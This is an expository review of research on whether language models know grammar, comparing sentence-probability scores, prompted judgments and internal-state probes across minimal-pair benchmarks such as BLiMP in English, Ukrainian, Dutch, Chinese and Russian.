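*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 670 pairs from BLiMP and 378 from a linguistics journal, asking about each pair in eight ways. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when tested by their probabilities than when asked for a judgment, while the reverse was true of models with 70 billion or more.

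The two methods often disagreed about the same pair. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. If, hypothetically, each method were right on 85% of pairs, they would agree on about 75% by chance, and a score of 0.25 would mean they agreed on only about 81%.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers report its own probabilities. If so, the answers should match that model's probabilities better than those of a nearly identical one, such as the same model trained from a different random start, but they did not. A model's answers are therefore evidence of what it can say about grammar, which may differ from what guides its next-word predictions.

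White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, rebuilt all 67 BLiMP paradigms with common, rare and very rare words. They asked whether each sentence was acceptable and counted a pair as correct if "yes" was more probable for the grammatical sentence, which removes a general bias towards "yes". These are average scores across the three levels of word frequency:

| Model | Training | Probability | Question |
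|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (the smaller of two) | Base | 77.3% | 52.9% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Base | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | Base | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | Instructions | 58.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Base | 75.3% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Instructions | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | Base | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | Instructions | 75.2% | 87.2% |

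Instruction training helped all three large models answer questions but made little difference to the probability scores of Llama and Qwen. Gemma's probability score fell by 18.5 points, although its answers were the best in the table. Judged by probabilities alone, Gemma would seem to barely know English grammar. White and Arase suggest that training for conversation makes the probability of a bare sentence depend on other things, such as how a reply in a dialogue usually looks.

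The average scores hide large differences between constructions. The next table gives averages over six base models, for the pairs with common words.

| What the pairs test | Probability | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Which noun "himself" or "herself" refers to (one of BLiMP's binding paradigms) | 65.3% | 90.5% |
| Which verbs can leave out their object | 66.6% | 87.0% |
| Agreement with a distracting noun in a relative clause | 65.5% | 82.3% |
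| Gaps in subject position, far from the filler | 95.7% | 75.5% |

Probability scores on the first three may be low because familiar word combinations favor the wrong sentence, as the distracting noun does in the agreement pairs. But asking for a judgment lowered the score on subject gaps by 20 points, so it isn't simply a cleaner measure of the same knowledge.

For smaller models, even good probability scores may understate what they have learned. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Scores were lowest with questions, higher with probabilities, and highest with a classifier trained on the models' internal states. On syntax, the models scored 56.1% with questions and 97% with the classifier. Chat training raised the scores on questions about grammatical form but hardly changed the classifier's results,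 which suggests that it mainly taught the models to use knowledge they already had. However, the classifier learned from labelled minimal pairs, so some of its 97% may come from the labels. The researchers lowered its score wherever a classifier could also succeed on random numbers, but this only partly solves the problem. Wang and colleagues avoided such labels by training on scrambled sentences, and their classifier also did better than probability when the sentences did not come in pairs.

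### Current chat models on single sentences

Chat models can now judge sentences one at a time much better than ChatGPT could in 2023. Tang and Qu tested whether models could replace people in checking benchmarks. They had three commercial models rate individual BLiMP sentences from 1 to 5, with the two sentences of a pair always in separate requests. The table shows how often each model's ratings, or its direct choice between the two sentences, favoured the same sentence as the majority of human judges.

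| Judge | Rating single sentences | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.1% | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81.2% | 93.7% |
| One person | Not tested | 86.9% |

All three models did better when they could see both sentences, as the smaller models had in 2023. The coarse scale probably made the difference look larger, since two sentences with the same rating show no preference. Still, the best model's separate ratings agreed with the majority more often than a single person choosing between the two sentences did. The models were less reliable in Quebec French, where their ratings matched the majority on 73.5% to 79.0% of pairs, compared with 86.2% for one person choosing between two sentences.

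These figures are a partial answer to Dentella and colleagues, since they show that some models can now give the kind of judgment that the 2023 models could not. But each pair is still scored by comparing two ratings, so the test doesn't show whether a model would draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable sentences where people do.

### When the order decides the answer

A model asked to choose between two sentences may prefer whichever comes first. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, measured this in 19 open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They wrote 1,444 pairs of standard and non-standard Ukrainian sentences and scored each pair by probability. They also gave the models the two sentences labelled A and B, asked which followed the standard, and then asked again with the order reversed.

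Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of pairs. They almost always gave the same letter, whichever sentence it stood for. No base model reached 20%, while four models trained to follow instructions exceeded 60%, the level the researchers had set in advance for trusting the answers. A 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 was consistent on only 19% of pairs but scored 84.6% on the questions, the third-highest result.

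Babarytskyi and colleagues treat this high score as a product of the preference for one letter. Their own scoring method suggests otherwise. For each order, they measured how strongly the model favoured the letter of the standard sentence, then averaged the two figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always leans towards A by 3 units and towards the standard sentence by 0.5. When the standard sentence is A, the figure is $3 + 0.5 = 3.5$, and when it is B, the figure is $-3 + 0.5 = -2.5$. The average is

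$$\frac{3.5 + (-2.5)}{2} = 0.5$$

The model answers "A" both times, but it is scored as correct because its lean towards A cancels out. A model with only this lean and no knowledge of Ukrainian would score about 50%. Gemma's 84.6% is therefore evidence that it had learned a good deal about Ukrainian, although asking it the question only once would give a useless answer.

Three of the four consistent models did about equally well by both methods. The fourth, an instruction-trained Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, did slightly better by probability (76.6% against 73.1%). The gap Hu and Levy found in English is evidently not universal, though four models are too few to say how common it is.

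Probability may also be measuring the wrong thing in some of the Ukrainian results. Standard Ukrainian changes the form of a name when addressing someone, so "Oleh" becomes "Olezhe". The models averaged 95.1% on subject-verb agreement by probability but 15.3% on this form of address, because they gave more probability to the ordinary form of the name. They also failed on a few phrases where common usage differs from the wording reference books require. A model trained on what people write will give the common wording more probability, but it may still be able to identify the standard one when asked. A Ukrainian version of Gemma trained on instructions scored 88.6% by probability and 98.6% when asked, although its answers fell just short of the 60% consistency level.

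### Models whose probabilities are private

The choice of method often depends on what access a company gives to its models. Hu and Levy left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their study because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities they needed. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary words from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

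This also limited the 2024 exchange. Hu and colleagues had pair probabilities for davinci2 and davinci3 but only answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the near-perfect minimal-pair scores and the better-than-human answers come from different models. Newer work has the same problem. Song and colleagues tested 21 models and the Ukrainian study tested 19, all of them open, while Tang and Qu could test the three commercial models only by prompting them.

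Researchers can therefore compare the two methods directly on open models, but this leaves out many of the most widely used systems. For those, they can ask about each pair in both orders and report how often the answers agree. Without the probabilities, though, they can't average out a strong preference for one position the way the Ukrainian study did.

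## Can sentence probability measure grammaticality?

A language model may give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one even if it has learned the rule involved. In lecture slides, the linguist Richard Futrell (2026) compares GPT-2's probabilities for two unrelated four-word strings. The ungrammatical "Snails died the old" gets about $2^{-49}$ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$, so the ungrammatical one is roughly 64 times as probable. GPT-2 does better when both strings contain the same words. It gives "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", a variation on Chomsky's example, about eight times the probability of the same words in reverse order.

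The probability a language model assigns to a sentence depends on the sentence's length, the rarity of its words, its plausibility and how the model splits it into tokens, as well as on its grammar. Minimal pairs keep most of these other factors constant, but they compare two sentences, and a linguist usually wants to know whether a single sentence is grammatical.

### Correcting for length and word frequency

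The simplest correction divides the log probability of a sentence by its number of tokens $N$. The result is the mean log probability:

$$\text{Mean LP}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(w_n \mid \text{the words before it})$$

This removes most of the effect of length but does nothing about rare words. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed in 2012 and Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin investigated in 2017, also subtracts the log of each word's overall frequency $p(w_n)$:

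$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\log P(w_n \mid \text{the words before it}) - \log p(w_n)\big]$$

SLOR is high when a sentence's words are more probable in context than they are in general. Hu and colleagues point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that SLOR equals the average pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of association, between each word and the words before it.

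This example applies both corrections to Futrell's strings. It uses total surprisals from GPT-2 but invented word frequencies, and it treats each word as one token.

| | The ancient crustaceans expired | Snails died the old |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal from GPT-2 | 55 bits | 49 bits |
| Mean log probability | −13.75 | −12.25 |
| Surprisal of the words from frequency alone | 4 + 14 + 21 + 17 = 56 bits | 19 + 13 + 4 + 11 = 47 bits |
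| SLOR | (56 − 55) / 4 = 0.25 | (47 − 49) / 4 = −0.5 |

Both strings have four words, so the ungrammatical one still has the higher mean log probability. The grammatical one has the higher SLOR, because most of its surprisal comes from rare words.

Hu and colleagues also tried two scores that compare the language model with a much cruder way of producing text. One asks how much more probable the sentence is under the model than under a program that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of size $V$:

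$$\log P(s) + N \log V$$

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this adds about 15.6 bits per token and corrects for length without dividing. The other score replaces the random program with one that picks tokens according to their frequency. It equals SLOR without the division by $N$.

Each of these corrections can bias the scores. SLOR always subtracts the full effect of word frequency, although a model that predicts rare words well from context may need less correction. It can also score a sentence higher because the model splits a word such as "crustaceans" into pieces. The later pieces are rare in general but nearly certain after the first, so they raise the average. Hu and colleagues note that, for any given correction, someone could build a set of sentences on which it fails. SLOR, for example, would fail on a set in which all the grammatical sentences use common words and all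 the ungrammatical ones use rare words. Correcting for length or frequency also doesn't remove the effect of a sentence's topic on its probability.

### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues explain why minimal pairs can work without such corrections. Suppose a writer first chooses a message $m$ and then either expresses it according to the rules of the language ($g = 1$) or makes an error ($g = 0$). The probability of a string $s$ is a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

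$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

A message here includes the choice of wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages. Each message then has exactly one grammatical string. A string is ungrammatical if no message leads to it without an error.

Errors are rare. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of making one, and let $K$ be the number of different errors possible at that point. Any particular error then multiplies the probability by about $\varepsilon/K$, and two errors multiply it by about $(\varepsilon/K)^2$. Under a few further assumptions, nearly all of a string's probability comes from one source, which gives two simple approximations:

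$$\log P(\text{grammatical string}) \approx \log P(m_g)$$

$$\log P(\text{ungrammatical string}) \approx \log P(m_u) + \log \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Here $m_g$ is the message of the grammatical string and $m_u$ is the most likely message behind the ungrammatical one. With invented values of $\varepsilon = 1/64$ and $K = 16$, the ratio is $2^{-10}$, so an error lowers a string's log probability by 10 bits. If both strings express the same message, the grammatical string's log probability is 10 bits higher, however plausible the message is. If the ungrammatical string's message is $2^{20}$ times as common, the ungrammatical string's log probability is 10 bits higher instead.

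This leads to a stricter definition of a minimal pair than "two sentences that differ in one small respect". The first string has to express a message grammatically. The second has to be ungrammatical, almost certainly an attempt at the same message, and exactly one error away from the first.

The example of the moon, which briefly came up earlier, shows how a pair can fail to meet this definition. Hu and colleagues combine "the" or "a" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges", which gives eight strings:

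| Subject | emerges | emerge |
|---|---|---|
| The moon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
| A moon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
| The moons | Ungrammatical | Grammatical |
| A moons | Ungrammatical | Ungrammatical |

GPT-2 gave the three grammatical strings lower surprisal on average, but it also tended to give lower surprisal to strings about a single moon. For example, "The moon emerge" had lower surprisal than "The moons emerge". This fits the framework, because "The moon emerge" is most likely a failed attempt at "The moon emerges", which expresses a much more common message. If each error adds 10 bits of surprisal, the ungrammatical string would be more probable whenever people write about one moon more than 1,024 times as often as about several.

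The paper is not quite consistent about this example. It counts all 15 combinations of a grammatical and an ungrammatical string as matched in meaning, and treats the seven that differ by one edit as minimal pairs, including "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge". But the definition allows each of the five ungrammatical strings at most one grammatical partner, because a string can't almost certainly be an attempt at one message and also almost certainly be an attempt at another. In practice, a researcher has to judge which sentence a reader would think the ungrammatical string was meant to be, because counting the letters that differ is not enough.

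### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues tested the argument's three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Mandarin Chinese. The English pairs came mostly from BLiMP and SCaMP, a similar collection divided into plausible and implausible halves. The team scored the English sentences with GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the Chinese sentences with a Chinese GPT-2 and a Chinese version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

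The first prediction is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are correlated, because both depend on the same message. The correlation should weaken as the sentences differ more in meaning. To measure this difference, the researchers used a separate model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then sorted the pairs into ten groups by the distance between the two lists. The results largely matched the prediction in both languages.

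This test is fairly easy to pass because the two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so almost any model of text, including a 5-gram model, would give them similar probabilities. The result does rule out the view that models give all ungrammatical strings the same tiny probability, but few people hold it.

The second, more demanding prediction is that the difference in log probability between the two sentences of a minimal pair should correlate with the difference in people's ratings of them. People's ratings of a sentence depend on how plausible its message is and how badly the sentence expresses it. The two sentences in a pair have the same message, so both differences should depend only on the error. Hu and colleagues took 1,883 English pairs from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading syntax journal, and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had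 already rated every sentence on a scale from 1 to 7.

Some of these pairs had almost nothing in common. One combined a sentence about bruised apples with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The researchers therefore dropped the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most in their letters. Among the rest, larger differences in probability correlated with larger differences in ratings, in both languages. If every error were equally rare, every true minimal pair would have the same gap in probability, so the gap could not correlate with ratings. The result suggests that the errors to which models assign especially low probability are also ones that people find especially bad.

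In English, this correlation weakened as the sentences in a pair grew less similar in meaning, as predicted. There was no clear sign of this in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in similarity, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect slightly different factors, or that the model measuring similarity was worse in Chinese. The sample is also small. If the filter removed a quarter of the 213 Chinese pairs, only about 16 were left in each of the ten groups, which is too few to tell whether the prediction is wrong for Chinese or the test was too weak.

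### Good on pairs and poor on single sentences

The third prediction concerns sentences that don't come in pairs. Leivada and colleagues had found that the best cut-off classified only about 60% of such sentences correctly, and Hu and colleagues expected this. They pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of five English collections and used the AUC to measure how well each score separated them. The AUC is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores above a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

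No score got above 0.75 with either model. Mean log probability and SLOR did best, so dividing by length helps somewhat. Yet the same models chose the right sentence in about 80% of the pairs.

Both results can hold at once because the comparisons are different. Suppose that four pairs have these total surprisals (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
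|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 bits | 24 bits |
| 2 | 30 bits | 34 bits |
| 3 | 40 bits | 44 bits |
| 4 | 50 bits | 54 bits |

The grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal in every pair, so the model scores 100%. To find the AUC, we compare each of the four grammatical sentences with each of the four ungrammatical ones. The grammatical sentence at 20 bits has lower surprisal than all four ungrammatical sentences, the one at 30 bits has lower surprisal than three, the one at 40 bits than two, and the one at 50 bits than one. The grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal in 10 of the 16 comparisons, so the AUC is 0.625. With 100 pairs spaced in the same way, the model would still get every pair right, but its AUC would be 0.505.

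So what matters for AUC is the cost of an error compared with how much messages vary in probability. If we add the assumption that the log probabilities of messages follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that an error costs $c$ bits, the AUC for a pool of minimal pairs is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error cost of 10 bits and a standard deviation of 20, the AUC is 0.64. Halving the standard deviation to 10 raises it to 0.76. This is how the corrections for length and frequency help. They don't make errors any more costly, but they remove some of the variation among messages.

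A simple proof also shows that no cut-off on raw probability can work. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so at most $1/p$ strings can have a probability of $p$ or more. If a model gives some ungrammatical string a probability of $2^{-50}$, at most $2^{50}$ strings can be at least as probable. Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many of them, and nearly all must therefore be less probable than the ungrammatical string.

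Hu and colleagues describe a real tension between the model's poor AUC and the fact that it almost always writes grammatical sentences. They connect this to mathematical results showing that a learner can often generate a language correctly without being able to decide which strings belong to it. Their own framework also helps explain it, because a model will almost always write grammatical sentences if the total probability of all errors is small. With $\varepsilon = 1/64$, only about 1.6% of the sentences that the model writes would contain an error, however much the individual probabilities of good and bad sentences overlap.

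Hu and colleagues also warn that studies with loosely matched pairs can make models look worse than they are. They give the example of the LI-Adger pairs used by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, on which models fell further behind people than on BLiMP. Some of that gap may come from differences between the messages of the paired sentences, though nobody has measured how much.

### A difference in kind

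A more basic objection than a poor AUC is that language models don't distinguish likelihood from grammaticality. Roni Katzir, one of the linguists behind the tests of parasitic gaps, wrote in 2023 that this distinction is "entirely foreign" to them. On this view, speakers can tell that a sentence is unlikely but grammatical, or common but wrong, whereas a language model learns only how likely strings are. According to Li and Kim, Katzir supported this with questions on which a chat model preferred a likely but ungrammatical continuation to a grammatical one. Hu and colleagues reply that such questions test more than grammar.

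Katzir still sees some use in probability. Hu and colleagues credit both a 2024 paper by Danny Fox and Katzir and the study of parasitic gaps with noting that probability can sometimes match grammaticality closely enough to be informative. Katzir mainly objects to treating the model as a theory of language. In his 2026 lecture *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, he compares this to a "biplane theory" of flying. He argues that science aims to explain rather than to approximate surface frequencies, and that a law can hold even when the data obscure it. For example, the English agreement rule holds even though people often write "the key to the cabinets are", and a system that only matched frequencies would reproduce the mistake along with the rule.

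Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, compare this attitude to that of a fish biologist who sees nothing to learn from submarines. They say it takes several forms. One argument is that models are so unlike people, and learn from so much more text, that their abilities are irrelevant to human language. Another is that models haven't learned the important properties of language. Targeted syntactic evaluation can test what models have learned, but not whether their abilities are relevant to human language.

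Hu and colleagues agree with the skeptics that probability and grammaticality are different things, that no probability cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and that a badly matched pair proves nothing. But they disagree with Leivada and colleagues, who see the need to compare sentences as a difference between models and people. Hu and colleagues think this need follows from what probability is, so any accurate model of text would share it.

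Their conclusion depends mainly on two of the assumptions. The first is that people express most messages grammatically, with an error rate that varies little between messages. This is false for some constructions. Hu and colleagues mention that people probably make more errors in triply nested clauses. The Ukrainian form of address "Olezhe" is a clearer problem, probably because many people write the ordinary form of the name instead. Where most writers break a rule, comparing probabilities will favour the error. The method therefore measures the grammar that writers mostly follow, which may differ from the grammar in a reference book.

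The other assumption is that text comes from messages and errors. It concerns how people write, not how a model works inside. The predictions therefore apply to any model that has learned the probabilities of strings reasonably well, whether or not it represents grammar separately from everything else. This means a high score on minimal pairs can't refute Katzir's claim that the model has no such distinction.

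Hao (2025) argues that the crisis language models have caused in Chomsky's tradition of linguistics is a social one, and that the "grammar vs probability" debate can't be resolved by intellectual means. This may be true of the quarrel between the two research communities, but researchers can test part of Katzir's claim, namely whether a model's internal states distinguish likelihood from grammaticality.

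### A classifier trained on damaged text

Researchers can look for information inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input. Wang and colleagues trained the probe mentioned earlier on ordinary sentences and damaged copies, so that it could not learn the peculiarities of BLiMP or CoLA.

They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and from old books, and damaged each one in one of three ways:

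- They inserted one to five random words, as in "Democratization Analysts constructed agreed".
- They deleted one to five words, as in "Good lad; I'll you".
- They shuffled five neighbouring words, as in "you reading Spencer Have been?"

Some of the original sentences may contain errors, and damaging a sentence sometimes leaves it odd but grammatical. To check this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 judge a sample, and it rejected about 94% of the damaged sentences.

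The probe reads the model's internal state $h$ at the last token of the sentence, usually the full stop. It multiplies each number in $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is undamaged:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The models' middle layers generally worked best. The table gives the range of results for six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. "Probability" means mean log probability.

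| Test | Measure | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP pairs | Accuracy | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP sentences without their partners | AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA | AUC | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym sentences | AUC | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

Probability barely does better than guessing on single SyntaxGym sentences, although the suites were designed to make probabilities informative within an item. The probe does better everywhere but still falls well short of perfect separation.

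The probe was not trained on deliberate agreement or binding errors, so its success on BLiMP suggests that the models represent quite different kinds of error in a similar way. Wang and colleagues also trained a probe on BLiMP and tested it on the damaged text, where it reached an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 in all six models.

The probe's advantage depends on the construction. On BLiMP's argument structure pairs it scored between 79% and 85%, compared with 65% to 73% for probability. But probability did better in all six models on words like "themselves" and on ellipsis, where the difference was up to 16 points.

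If the probe simply measured how natural a sentence sounds, it should also prefer plausible sentences to implausible ones. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of grammatical sentences such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did substantially worse than probability on these pairs. Its scores also correlated only weakly or moderately with sentence probability (0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and 0.34 to 0.47 on CoLA). Adding sentence probability to the probe's input did not consistently improve its performance. This may be because the internal states already contain most of that information, since a second probe could predict the mean log probability from them fairly well.

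### An English probe on Dutch and Chinese

Wang and colleagues then applied the probe to other languages without retraining it. These are the results on minimal pairs, where probability should be at its best:

| Model | Dutch: probability | Dutch: probe | Chinese: probability | Chinese: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 75% | 69% | 59% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84% | 77% | 65% | 69% |
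| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 82% | 73% | 61% | 73% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 86% | 84% | 62% | 75% |

Probability did better than the English probe on the Dutch pairs in every model and worse on the Chinese pairs in every model. The probe scored higher in Dutch than in Chinese, as one might expect since Dutch is much closer to English, but probability did too well in Dutch for the probe to match it. When the researchers scored each Dutch sentence separately, the probe was slightly ahead in three models and clearly ahead in the fourth (0.73 against 0.63).

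On a Russian collection of single sentences, the AUC for probability was between 0.44 and 0.47, worse than guessing, while the probe reached 0.58 to 0.65. In the framework of Hu and colleagues, the AUC can fall below 0.5 when the ungrammatical sentences in a collection tend to express more common messages than the grammatical ones. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than the English one, perhaps because English dominates the models' training text.

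### Pulling probability and grammar apart

Even if the probe's scores correlate only weakly with probability, it might still rely on probability some of the time. In July 2026, Li and Kim tested this directly by changing the sentences used to build a probe.

Their probe is simpler than that of Wang and colleagues. It relies on a direction, the difference between the average internal state of the grammatical sentences ($\mu_1$) and that of the ungrammatical ones ($\mu_0$):

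$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

They shift all the internal states so that their average is zero, then classify a new sentence with state $x$ as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x > 0$. This lets them judge a sentence without comparing it to another, which is what Leivada and colleagues had asked for.

To separate grammar from probability, they built the direction $\theta$ from three different selections of sentences:

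| Selection | Grammatical sentences | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Any | Any |
| Favour | From the most probable 20% | From the least probable 20% |
| Counter | From the least probable 20% | From the most probable 20% |

A probe that relied on probability would learn from the Counter selection to associate low probability with being grammatical, so its accuracy on new sentences should fall sharply. Across the 25 models, which had between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, the largest drop was 3.2 percentage points, and some models improved. The Favour selection made equally little difference. The Counter selection often made a successful probe fail, but only in the smallest models.

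This is better evidence against a purely probabilistic explanation than the correlations are, because the researchers themselves changed the relation between the two properties. It also doesn't depend on a particular kind of error, since they built each probe from sentences outside its test set.

Li and Kim also tested whether the probe detects acceptability, which depends on meaning as well as grammar. They built a direction from the plausible half of SCaMP and tested it on the implausible half, where every sentence is odd but only some are ungrammatical. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on average. They also built directions from contrasts in plausibility, truth and other properties. About 11% of the grammar probes worked on these contrasts, compared with about 56% on other kinds of grammatical error, so there is some overlap.

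To find out whether the overlap explains the result, they removed it. If $\varphi$ is the direction for, say, plausibility, the part of $\theta$ that points the same way is its projection onto $\varphi$, and subtracting it gives a corrected direction:

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \varphi}{\|\varphi\|^2}\,\varphi$$

The corrected probes worked about as well as the original ones. As a check, the researchers also subtracted a direction built from other grammatical errors, and the probes could then no longer distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. So these models seem to represent grammaticality in a way that neither probability nor plausibility fully explains.

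The signal also appears only once the sentence becomes ungrammatical. For 40 of BLiMP's paradigms, the researchers knew which word causes the error. Probes built from the internal state at that word did better than chance in all 25 models, while probes built from the word just before it did not.

The effect is modest, though. When Li and Kim built the direction from LI-Adger and tested it on all of BLiMP, it worked on 94% of the paradigms in the best model but only 13% in the smallest. Even in the five models with the strongest signal, the English probes classified only about two thirds of individual sentences correctly. When comparing the two sentences in a BLiMP pair, the probes did up to 13 points worse than probability in the small models and up to 7 points better in the large ones. Li and Kim therefore recommend using probes and probability together.

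### What a probe does not show

A successful probe shows that a model's internal states contain information about grammaticality, but not that the model uses this information to predict the next word. Li and Kim suggest that some of it may never reach the output probabilities, which would explain why probes and probabilities do well on different constructions. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers would have to change the internal state along the probe's direction and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to produce an error. Kumon and Yanaka did something similar for fillers and gaps by swapping the outputs of individual components.

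Both groups trained their probes on two labels, so the probes had to sort sentences into two kinds even if the model itself has no sharp boundary between them. The probes' modest accuracy on single sentences suggests that the model's boundary is blurred.

Neither study explains how a sentence ends up on the grammatical or ungrammatical side of the boundary. In most theories of syntax, a sentence is ungrammatical because the rules can't give it a structure. Li and Kim did not test whether the sentences on the ungrammatical side lack such a structure inside the model, and their probes missed some kinds of error in every model.

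It is also unclear where the distinction comes from. Nobody labels sentences as grammatical during training, but web text includes grammar lessons and linguistics papers with labelled examples, possibly including the BLiMP paper. Li and Kim suggest repeating the experiments on models trained on text in which such material is carefully controlled. Wang and colleagues tested only fully trained models, whose training data contained trillions of tokens. They leave open whether a model could develop the same distinction from as much language as a person encounters.
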